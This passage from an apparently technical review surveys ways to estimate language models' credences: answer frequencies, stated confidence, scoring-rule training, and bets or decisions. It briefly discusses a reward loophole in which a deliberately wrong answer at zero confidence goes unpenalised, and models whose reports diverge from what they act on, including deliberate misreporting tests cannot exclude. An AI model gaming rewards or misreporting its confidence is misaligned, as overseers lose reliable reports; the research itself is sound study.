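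When an answer has several wordings, the distortion also depends on how the probability is split among them. Suppose the 0.80 consists of 0.40 for "Danube" and 0.40 for "The", which is always followed by "Danube". At a temperature of 0.5, the three options have weights of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the Danube's share is 0.89, compared with 0.94 if it had only one wording. So a researcher who knows only the grouped answers can't undo the effect of temperature by rescaling the log-odds.

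In reply, Keeling and Street propose sampling at the training temperature, typically 1, with a top-*p* threshold of 1, which excludes no tokens. The answers then come from the distribution the model learned. Published studies often depart from these settings. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but truncated with both top-*p* and top-*k*, and Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5.

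The reply removes the distortion but does not explain why the undistorted distribution should reveal a credence, a gap that Keeling and Street point out. A share of 0.80 might reflect a credence of 0.80 or, as Wagner and Abend object, only how often people write each answer. Calibration would not settle which, because a share can match the rate of correct answers even if the model has no belief.

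A temperature of 1 doesn't reliably give the best-calibrated frequencies either. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Lamb and colleagues found that the average gap between answer frequency and accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.36 at a temperature of 1 and 0.16 at 0.5. A temperature fitted on separate questions with known answers reduced the gap to 0.06. When the model could read a passage containing the answer, the gap was about 0.05 at all three settings. The fitted temperature is the sensible choice for predicting errors. As a measure of credence, it has the same weakness as Dixon's correction of token probabilities, because fitting to correct answers can remove a model's real overconfidence along with the distortion.

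### When agreement tracks correctness

Even if the frequency of an answer is not a credence, it might show how likely the answer is to be right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family without built-in reasoning. The students asked a model each question 50 times, using graduate-level multiple-choice science problems and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between the majority answer's share and its correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and question set, but it was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

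The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but they were not the most accurate. On the science questions, its majority answer made up 89% of its samples on average and was right 48% of the time, compared with 82% and 52% for the middle-sized model. Even when at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Some of the agreement in multiple-choice tests came from the positions of the options, so shuffling them between samples is a simple precaution.

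The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found that answer frequency rose with accuracy across 36 combinations of models and question sets, but it does not treat that frequency as a probability of being correct. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were identical. For example, if three of four wrong answers match, three of the six possible pairs are identical, so the chance is 0.5.

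Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a standard set of mathematics problems, it went from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so the two settings were wrong on different questions, but the result held in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions on which both settings produced at least two errors. At the same time, the proportion of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore right more often, but when the model is wrong, its answers are less likely to disagree and give the error away. (Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between the trains of thought.)

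Frequencies also depend on how the researcher words the question. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model for the same facts in two wordings, 16 times each, and the frequency differed by 0.16 on average. Across six other models, the differences grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that they weren't caused by having too few samples. Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a precise frequency for that prompt, but another wording of the same question may give a different frequency.

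Answer frequency can't distinguish between questions that a model always answers the same way. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. A person who is nearly certain might also go along with a unanimous group, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the model's credence was low. But Xu and colleagues also tested how well the model answered related questions, such as those about other facts in a person's career. In one set of tests on facts that had been answered correctly every time, accuracy fell by 18% for the third of facts with the best-answered related questions and by 29% for the third with the worst.

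## Estimating credence from stated confidence

The most direct way to estimate a model's credence is to ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence takes one extra line of output, works on closed models and is explicitly about whether a claim is true, which is why Wagner and Abend prefer it to string probabilities. But a model may write "95%" either because it has a credence of 0.95 or because people often write "95%" in that position.

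Early results conflicted on whether stated confidence is more reliable than estimates from sampling. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues asked chat models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. These stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities estimated by sampling. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to overstate their confidence and that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide.

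Comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities depend heavily on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and stated confidences of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. They then calculated how often each measure scored a right answer higher than a wrong one. This was 70% for stated confidence. For token probabilities, it was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the prompt that had asked for a guess and its probability.

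### Four ways to ask

Most studies use one of four formats:

- A single number: "Which is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper? Give your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100."
- A verbal grade: "Answer, then say whether you are certain, fairly confident, unsure or guessing."
- Several candidates: "What is Europe's second-longest river? Give your two best guesses, each with a probability."
- A full distribution: "List every plausible answer with its probability, including 'none of the above'. The probabilities must sum to 1."

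Verbal grades need a table that converts them to numbers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, base theirs on studies of how people understand such phrases. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, "quite likely" 0.70 to 0.80 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. A researcher who uses midpoints would read "very likely" as 0.85, whether the credence was 0.81 or 0.89. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, rejected the alternative of giving each grade the share of its answers that were right. They considered it circular, because the correct answers would then help determine the model's supposed confidence.

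Asking for several candidates makes the model consider alternatives, but the probabilities may not be coherent. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of two rival answers add up to 110%. They propose asking for a full distribution, which must add up to 100% and includes "none of the above" for answers the model has not listed. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4.1's confidence and its accuracy was 0.26 when it gave a single number, 0.18 with two guesses and 0.14 with a full distribution. On open questions, the gap was 0.28, 0.19 and 0.10.

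The full distribution did worse on competition mathematics, where a small Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and its calibration worsened. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a model having few plausible alternatives to list when it works step by step towards one result.

### Confidence in an answer and credence in a proposition

A single number usually measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If a model replies "the Dnieper, 70" when asked whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer, its credence that the Danube is longer is at most 0.30, and lower if it gives any credence to the rivers being equally long. If it replies "the Dnieper, 40" when asked for Europe's second-longest river, the remaining 0.60 could be split in any way between the Danube and other rivers.

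Confidence in one's own answer also tends to be high for a legitimate reason: a model that picks the more probable of two answers should never report less than 50 out of 100. To measure credence in a particular proposition, a researcher should therefore ask about that proposition directly: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?"

A model can state an uninformative probability even when the prompt names the claim. In a further test, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and let the model write only its probability. The models' probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones that another model had given. They also changed when the researchers replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with another that expressed the same proposition. When the researchers supplied a model's own answer, its confidence moved by at most 0.022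 on average in any setting, so supplying an answer did not itself cause these failures. The test covered only five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

### From the reply to a number

Researchers can ask for the answer and the confidence together or ask for the confidence in a second prompt. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) tests these as separate methods. A program then has to find the number in the reply. The program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) looks for a percentage, then a decimal, then a phrase such as "85 out of 100", and accepts only values within the permitted range.

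Restricting the reply in advance is easier. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, required an integer on a line of its own, because without this requirement about 8% of replies in their pilot contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90". If the scale runs from *l* to *u*, a reported confidence *c* becomes (*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), so 84 on a scale from 20 to 100 is 0.80.

The written number is only one of those the model might have written. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use the rest by weighting every possible digit by its token probability:

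$$\text{confidence in \%} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit of a model's stated confidence is 9 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. At a low temperature the model writes "95", the most probable number. The average weighted by these probabilities is 85 + 4 = 89. If 9 had a probability of 0.9 instead, the model would still write "95", but the average would be higher.

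The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the model conditions the second on the first. An exact average would need an extra run for each possible tens digit. The formula also assumes a two-digit answer with one token per digit, so 100 needs separate treatment.

When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews, it wrote only eight different confidence values and gave 95 for more than half of the reviews. The weighted average produced 630 different values, which made it much easier to choose a cut-off. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to discard 39.7% of the classifications using the written numbers, but 28.1% using the averages. Across four classification tasks, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.89, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was almost identical (0.235 and 0.234). The average can distinguish between answers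 that have the same written confidence, but it does not correct a general tendency to overstate confidence.

For models that return no token probabilities, researchers can ask the model for its confidence several times and average the replies. How much this helps depends on the questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a Claude model's confidence in an answer varied between repeats with an average standard deviation of 0.02 on a broad set of exam questions and 0.13 on graduate-level science questions.

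### Round numbers, high numbers and imitation

Dai and Wang gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right in 79% of those cases.

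Rounding to the nearest five percent changes a credence by at most 0.025. This rarely matters in the middle of the scale, but it matters near the ends, where 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1 and 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. A stated confidence of 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so researchers who use log-odds have to replace it with a lower number. Choosing 99.5 percent instead of 99 about doubles the odds.

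Models still favor round numbers on scales that contain few of them. On a scale from 3 to 38, 7 of the 36 integers are multiples of five, or 19%, but GPT-5.2 chose one 58% of the time. It also gave numbers well outside the scale in 9% of its replies. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the usual 0 to 100 scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence, the reports still clustered near the top. A model that writes 95 out of habit therefore reports a confidence of 0.95 on the usual scale and 0.875 on the new one.

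A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini, and all the models' reports separated right answers from wrong ones better. But coarser scales did worse in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which tested four other models on probability problems with known solutions. The models' average error was 7 to 12 percentage points larger on scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 than on the usual scale. These scales require an awkward conversion from percentages, which may explain part of the difference.

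Dai and Wang suspect that models favour certain numbers when stating confidence because those numbers are common in their training text. In two open models, over 90% of the probability on the leading number tokens belonged to multiples of five. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models post-trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they pick an integer from a range, so a general preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. Both findings are consistent with models imitating people, who say "95% sure" far more often than "93% sure". Imitation may not be the whole explanation, since *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found information inside a Gemma model about the confidence it was about to state, and the answer's token probabilities did not account for that information.

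Verbal expressions of certainty have a similar problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a second model rate how decisive each step of a train of thought sounded. They compared these ratings with three estimates of the models' confidence, based on internal states, token probabilities and resampled continuations. The wording did not reliably match any of the three, and training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match. The estimates also disagreed substantially with each other about the same text, so some of the mismatch may come from the estimates themselves.

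### The same questions in three formats

If stated confidence reflects a stable credence, ranking a model's answers by confidence should give roughly the same order in different formats. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 3,000 questions, half on facts and half on mathematics. The researchers measured its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal grades, and as a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 points and a pass scored 0.

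The researchers had decided in advance that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats would count as agreement. They found correlations of 0.126 between numbers and grades, −0.069 between numbers and decisions, and 0.247 between grades and decisions.

The models reported a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. If a model has credence *p* in its answer, the expected score for giving it is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points, so the model should answer whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had reported 90 or more. Either the reported confidence or the decision to pass did not reflect the models' credence, or the models had no stable credence.

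The near-zero correlations arise partly because 87% of the numbers lie between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation for another format to correlate with. This crowding cannot explain the weak correlation between grades and decisions, which did not involve the numbers, but that correlation may be limited because a yes-or-no decision allows only a coarse ranking.

The experiment covers one family of models from 2024, none of them large. Small models may misunderstand a scoring rule or fall back on a stock number, so although the result is a good reason not to assume that formats agree, it is poor evidence of how much they disagree in current models. Dai and Wang's results suggest that stated confidence is more informative in stronger models. GPT-5.2 stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.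 But most of GPT-5.2's reports fell on a few values. Dai and Wang also did not compare numbers with grades or decisions, so we don't know from their experiment whether the three formats would agree in a model that strong.

### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes make a better estimate by guessing twice and taking the average. In November 2026, Jhang published a test of a version of this on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang compared asking a model for a single probability with asking it for five estimates of that probability, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. The weighted mean of the five was used as the model's estimate.

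In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted mean is 1.925%.

Jhang looked for five biases: being swayed by irrelevant numbers, hindsight, neglecting base rates, preferring a default, and judging "A and B" more probable than B. Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, some of the biases themselves and some of the change of format, and 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was harmful. Jhang told the open model gpt-oss-120b what had happened and then asked how probable that outcome was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the model's error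 by about 10 percentage points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same test by about 4.

A follow-up with four other models tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. It used problems that Bayes' rule solves exactly, and pairs of problems that stated the same facts as success rates in one problem and failure rates in the other. All figures are in percentage points.

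| Request | Average error on Bayes problems | Difference between success and failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| One number after step-by-step calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates made the models less sensitive to the wording but less accurate on the Bayes problems. Calculating step by step made them less sensitive and more accurate. Asking for weights as well made them more sensitive and less accurate than asking for estimates alone. The request itself caused this, since the errors barely changed when Jhang ignored the weights in those replies.

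A model writes its five estimates in one reply, with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent. Asking for five estimates also doesn't make the model consider rival answers, as Wang and colleagues' full distribution does. There is stronger evidence for asking what else might be true than for asking for the same probability five times.

### Training for accurate reports

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one. The best-known example is the squared error, or Brier score. Let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *r* be the reported probability. The penalty is (*y* − *r*)². For an agent with a credence of *q*, the expected penalty is

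$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *q*, so any exaggeration raises the expected penalty. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in the Danube claim expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, 0.1825 if it reports 0.95 and 0.20 if it reports 1. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between *y* and *r* would encourage exaggeration, because the same agent would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1.

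Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error to the number tokens themselves. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model writes the number *i*, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The model's expected penalty is the average of the expected penalties for each number it could write, weighted by the probability that it writes that number. This average is lowest when the model always writes the number with the lowest expected penalty. If the model is right two thirds of the time on a certain kind of question, that number is 67. A perfectly trained model would write 67 every time, so its written number would equal the probability-weighted average of the numbers it could write.

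Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for the Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for the Ministral model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for the Qwen model. Training on numbers also helped the grades "high", "medium" and "low" separate right answers from wrong ones.

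If a model learns its answers and its confidence together, the squared error alone creates a loophole, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. Damani and colleagues (2025) closed it with a reward of *y* − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is now 1 if the answer is right. A model with a chance *q* of being right can expect

$$q^2-(c-q)^2$$

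The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then reporting *c* = *q*. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training improved all the formats they compared, but the full distribution was still the best calibrated on nearly all their tests.

The derivation for an agent assumes that it already has a credence and wants to minimise its expected penalty. Training adjusts a model's weights to bring its reports closer to how often it is right, whether or not it has such a credence or goal. Like Dixon's correction of token probabilities, training can therefore remove real overconfidence from the reported number. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a class of claims about rivers, and 70% of the claims are true. During training, the model might revise that credence, or it might learn to write "70" after questions about rivers while the rest of its behaviour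 still reflects 0.9. Even if its reports were perfectly calibrated, we could not tell from them which had happened, or that the credence had been 0.9 before training.

One response is to train the model to state a confidence that matches its other outputs instead of the correct answers. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, added a phrase such as "very likely" to each answer according to how many of the others were compatible with it, and trained the model on these answers. They measured how well the phrases matched the answer frequencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and between 0.71 and 0.79 after training with the better of two methods.

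Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, used the token probability of the answer as the target for stated confidence. The average difference between stated confidence and token probability fell from 10 to 5 percentage points in a Gemma model but rose from 23 to 49 in a Mistral model. The improvement in Gemma is ambiguous, because most of its values were already above 90 and training may simply have made it report high numbers more uniformly.

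Training a model to state its own answer frequencies as its confidence keeps the correct answers from influencing what it reports, but the model also learns any distortion in those frequencies. For example, if sampling at a particular temperature exaggerates the model's certainty, the model will learn to overstate it. Its stated confidence and answer frequency will then agree because of the training, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either one measures a credence.

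## Estimating credence from choices and bets

Training can change the confidence a model writes without changing its other behavior. A researcher can instead estimate credence from the model's choices, by offering it bets or other decisions with known gains and losses and working out which credence would make those choices sensible. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it does require some idea of the model's preferences.

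### From bets to a credence

Suppose a model can bet on the Danube claim, gaining *r* units if the Danube is longer and losing 1 unit if it isn't. With a credence of *p*, its expected gain is

$$pr-(1-p)=p(r+1)-1$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). An agent that wants to maximise its expected winnings should accept above this threshold and decline below it. The threshold is 0.2 when the possible gain is 4, 0.5 when it is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0.25.

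One choice gives only an upper or a lower bound, but a series of choices bounds the credence on both sides. If the model accepts gains of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 but declines 1/4 and 1/9, its credence lies between 0.75 and 0.80. Offering a gain of 0.29 would halve that interval.

Any yes-or-no decision with known costs works in the same way. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models whether to give a new case a positive label, and stated the cost of a false positive and of a false negative. The positive label is the cheaper choice when

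$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false positive}+\text{cost of a false negative}}$$

The experiment used nine pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so if a model switches labels once, the switch shows its credence to within 0.1. Some models switched back and forth, which no single credence can explain. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made an orderly series of choices in every problem, but Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% of the hardest ones. When choices vary from run to run, a researcher can repeat each offer to find the stakes that the model accepts half the time. An agent's decision threshold is the credence at which it is equally likely to accept and decline.

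### Why the bracket depends on preferences

The rule above assumes that a unit lost matters as much as a unit gained. If it matters *k* times as much, the threshold becomes *k*/(*r* + *k*). With *k* = 2, the same five answers about the Danube imply a credence between 0.86 and 0.89 instead of between 0.75 and 0.80. In log-odds, the estimate shifts by log *k* whatever the stakes, so further bets on the Danube can't reveal *k*, but bets on a fair coin can, because an agent with *k* = 2 will accept them only when the gain exceeds 2 units. Savage's comparison with coin tosses avoids the problem because both options offer the same prize.

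The size of a stake is just as ambiguous. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) proposes using the amount a model bets in a pretend prediction market as a numerical signal of its confidence. But an agent that maximises its expected wealth will spend everything it has on tickets that cost 0.75 and pay 1 if the Danube is longer, whether its credence is 0.8 or 0.99. An agent with credence *p* above 0.75 that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth will spend the fraction (*p* − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) of that wealth, which is 20% for a credence of 0.8. The stake therefore shows how far the credence is above 0.75 only if the agent bets in the second way.

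In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tried to estimate models' preferences from their choices. They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models programming contracts in series of nine. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model stated its chance of success. For each model, a cut-off in this stated chance predicted nearly all of its decisions, and the cut-offs implied that every model was averse to risk. The researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated chances, which were too high.

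That conclusion treats the stated chance as the credence. A model that declines whenever it states less than 80% may be reporting accurately and giving losses four times the weight of gains, or it may have no aversion to risk and write "80%" when its credence is 0.5. The data fit both explanations. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the cut-off by itself. It asked for the chance and the decision on the same line, so the number was already in the model's context when it decided.

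### Choices that contradict stated confidence

Asking for the confidence and the choice in separate prompts is a harder test. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 how likely each event was. In another prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market price for the event, and told it to bet according to its own estimate. If the model puts the probability at 0.6 and the market puts it at 0.45, the model should bet that the event will happen. Risk aversion might make the bet smaller but shouldn't change its direction.

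No model bet in the direction of its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models had chosen the right side in every bet on a fair coin. The bets weren't random either, since their directions hardly changed when the researchers told the models to maximise a different function of their wealth.

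Some of the contradiction may come from the confidence estimates. One of them was the token probability of "T" when the model had to reply "T" or "F", and a chat model with a credence of 0.6 may put nearly all its probability on "T". That model would be right to bet against the event at a price of 0.8, even though its token probability is above the price. But many bets also contradicted the models' stated confidence, which doesn't have this problem. The models saw the market price only when betting, but this doesn't explain the mismatches well either, because a price of 0.45 is a reason to lower an estimate of 0.6 towards 0.45, not below it. However, a model could have reached a new estimate by reasoning again in the betting prompt.

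Pal and colleagues also gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool, which they described as reliable and told the models to use only when unsure. They checked only whether models searched less often when they were more confident, without assuming a threshold for searching. The rank correlation was usually positive but moderate, and it was about zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. Across all their experiments, better-calibrated models were barely more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17, though seven models are too few to estimate this well.

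Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer, which neither experiment above did. Each of their ten models earned 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored 0 for declining to answer, so a model should answer only if its credence in the answer is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is the betting rule with *r* = 1/λ. As λ rose from 0.1 to 100, the threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models still answered almost every question.

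On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions agreed with the rule in 12% to 62% of cases. Applying the rule to each model's stated confidence instead improved every model's score. Stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the decisions did not reflect. It also stayed about the same as the penalty rose, as a credence should, because the size of the penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right.

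These results are compatible with those of Barkan and colleagues, who always offered the same stakes, because a model can apply a consistent cut-off to its stated confidence but fail to adjust it when the stakes change.

### Tests that assume no preferences

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues examine whether any reasonable preferences could reconcile a model's choices with its stated probabilities. They ask the model for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, on cases where they know the truth, and then apply two tests.

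In the information test, once we know a model's stated probability, we should learn nothing more about the truth from its action. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and calls the other 60 healthy, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated for this group, but the model's decisions separate the ill from the healthy better than chance, so they draw on information that the 30% figure leaves out. An agent's attitude to risk could change how many patients it diagnoses, but if it had only the 30% figure to go on, it could not pick out the ill ones better than chance.

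**The direction test.** As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Let *q<sub>a</sub>*(*p*) be the share of cases with stated probability *p* in which the model takes action *a*, and let *d<sub>a</sub>* be how much more that action is worth when the disease is present than when it is absent. The test requires that

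$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

never falls as *p* rises. The researchers don't know the values *d<sub>a</sub>*, so they search for any set that works, excluding the trivial one in which all the actions have the same value. With only two actions, the requirement is that the share of one of them rises steadily, or at least never falls.

The theorem behind the tests concerns a broad class of near-rational agents. Such an agent needn't always take the best action. It chooses the probabilities of its actions to maximise

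$$\sum_a q_a v_a - C(q)$$

where *v<sub>a</sub>* is the expected value of action *a* given the agent's credence, and *C* is a convex penalty that can make it worthwhile to vary its actions. One choice of *C* gives the softmax formula, with expected values in place of token scores.

Any such agent that reports its credence must pass both tests. Its credence fixes the expected values and therefore the probabilities of its actions. Which action it then draws is a matter of chance and carries no information about the patient. For the direction test, let *q* be the agent's best choice when the values are *v*, and *q*′ its best choice when they are *v*′. Since *q* does at least as well as *q*′ under *v*, and *q*′ at least as well as *q* under *v*′, adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

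$$\sum_a (q'_a-q_a)(v'_a-v_a)\ge 0$$

When the credence rises from *p* to *p*′, each *v<sub>a</sub>* changes by (*p*′ − *p*)*d<sub>a</sub>*, so the sum in the direction test cannot fall.

Conversely, if a model passes both the information test and the direction test, an agent with some penalty *C*, whose credences really were the stated probabilities, would produce the same data. If the model passes the information test, a table of its action probabilities at each stated probability captures everything in the data that links its actions to the truth. If it also passes the direction test, then by convex analysis some *C* makes every row of that table an optimal choice.

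However, a model can pass these tests without reporting its actual credences. A model that always reported 0.94 when its credence was 0.8, and stretched its other credences in the same way, would still pass, because its reports would preserve the order of its credences and all the information in them. Even a model that always reported 0.2 for 0.8 and 0.8 for 0.2 could pass, because the tests don't rule out that it has the opposite preferences. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

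The theorem also requires that an action's value depend only on the action and the truth. If a model preferred to diagnose older patients for some reason unrelated to their risk, and older patients were ill more often, it would fail the information test even if its report were honest. The researchers exclude such preferences on purpose, because otherwise some set of preferences could explain any behaviour.

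The tests covered four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The four model settings were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each received 200 cases per task, five times each, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations failed the information test, because the 95% confidence interval for conditional mutual information was above zero every time. This measure is zero if the action adds no information about the truth once the stated probability is known. To see how much the action added, the researchers predicted the truth from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together.

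| Model setting | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

In four of the 16 combinations, adding the action didn't improve the prediction at all. We should also expect small failures from a model that rounds its reports. If it writes "30%" for credences of 0.28 and 0.32, its actions can reveal which it had. The universal failure therefore shows that stated probabilities don't fully capture what the models act on, but for the stronger models it is weak evidence of a more serious problem.

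The direction test went better. Nine combinations showed a strict shift in a consistent direction, and six were compatible with a shift that sometimes pauses. Only Llama on the fever task showed a clear violation.

### Bad beliefs and bad decisions

A model's choices can match its reported beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had a Gemini model play a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing a secretly chosen piece. The model captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the chosen one, and only one of them was. Its captures were consistent with its stated probabilities, but those probabilities were much too high.

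Sun and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by supplying both the costs and the evidence. Each problem includes a table of past cases constructed to have a known correct probability. They measure regret, the extra expected cost of an action compared with the best one, and split it into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the regret the model would have had if it had followed its stated probability. The residual is the regret from its actual choice minus the belief loss. For example, suppose the penalty is 7 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative, so the positive label is the better choice when its probability is above 0.7. If the correct probability is 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for the positive label and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for the negative label. If the model states 0.6, following that probability would mean choosing the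 negative label, so the belief loss is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1. If the model instead chooses the positive label, its total regret is 0 and the residual is −1. A negative residual suggests that the model acted on a better estimate than the one it reported.

In problems with three features, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had an average belief loss of 0.007 and a residual of 0.022, as fractions of the largest possible regret. With medium reasoning, the figures were 0.005 and 0.000, so reasoning removed almost all the error in applying the costs but little of the error in belief. The measured error in belief also depends on which probability counts as correct. When Sun and colleagues used the frequency among exactly matching past cases as the standard, average regret in the five-feature problems fell by 25%, so the models may have been making a different but defensible inference from the table.

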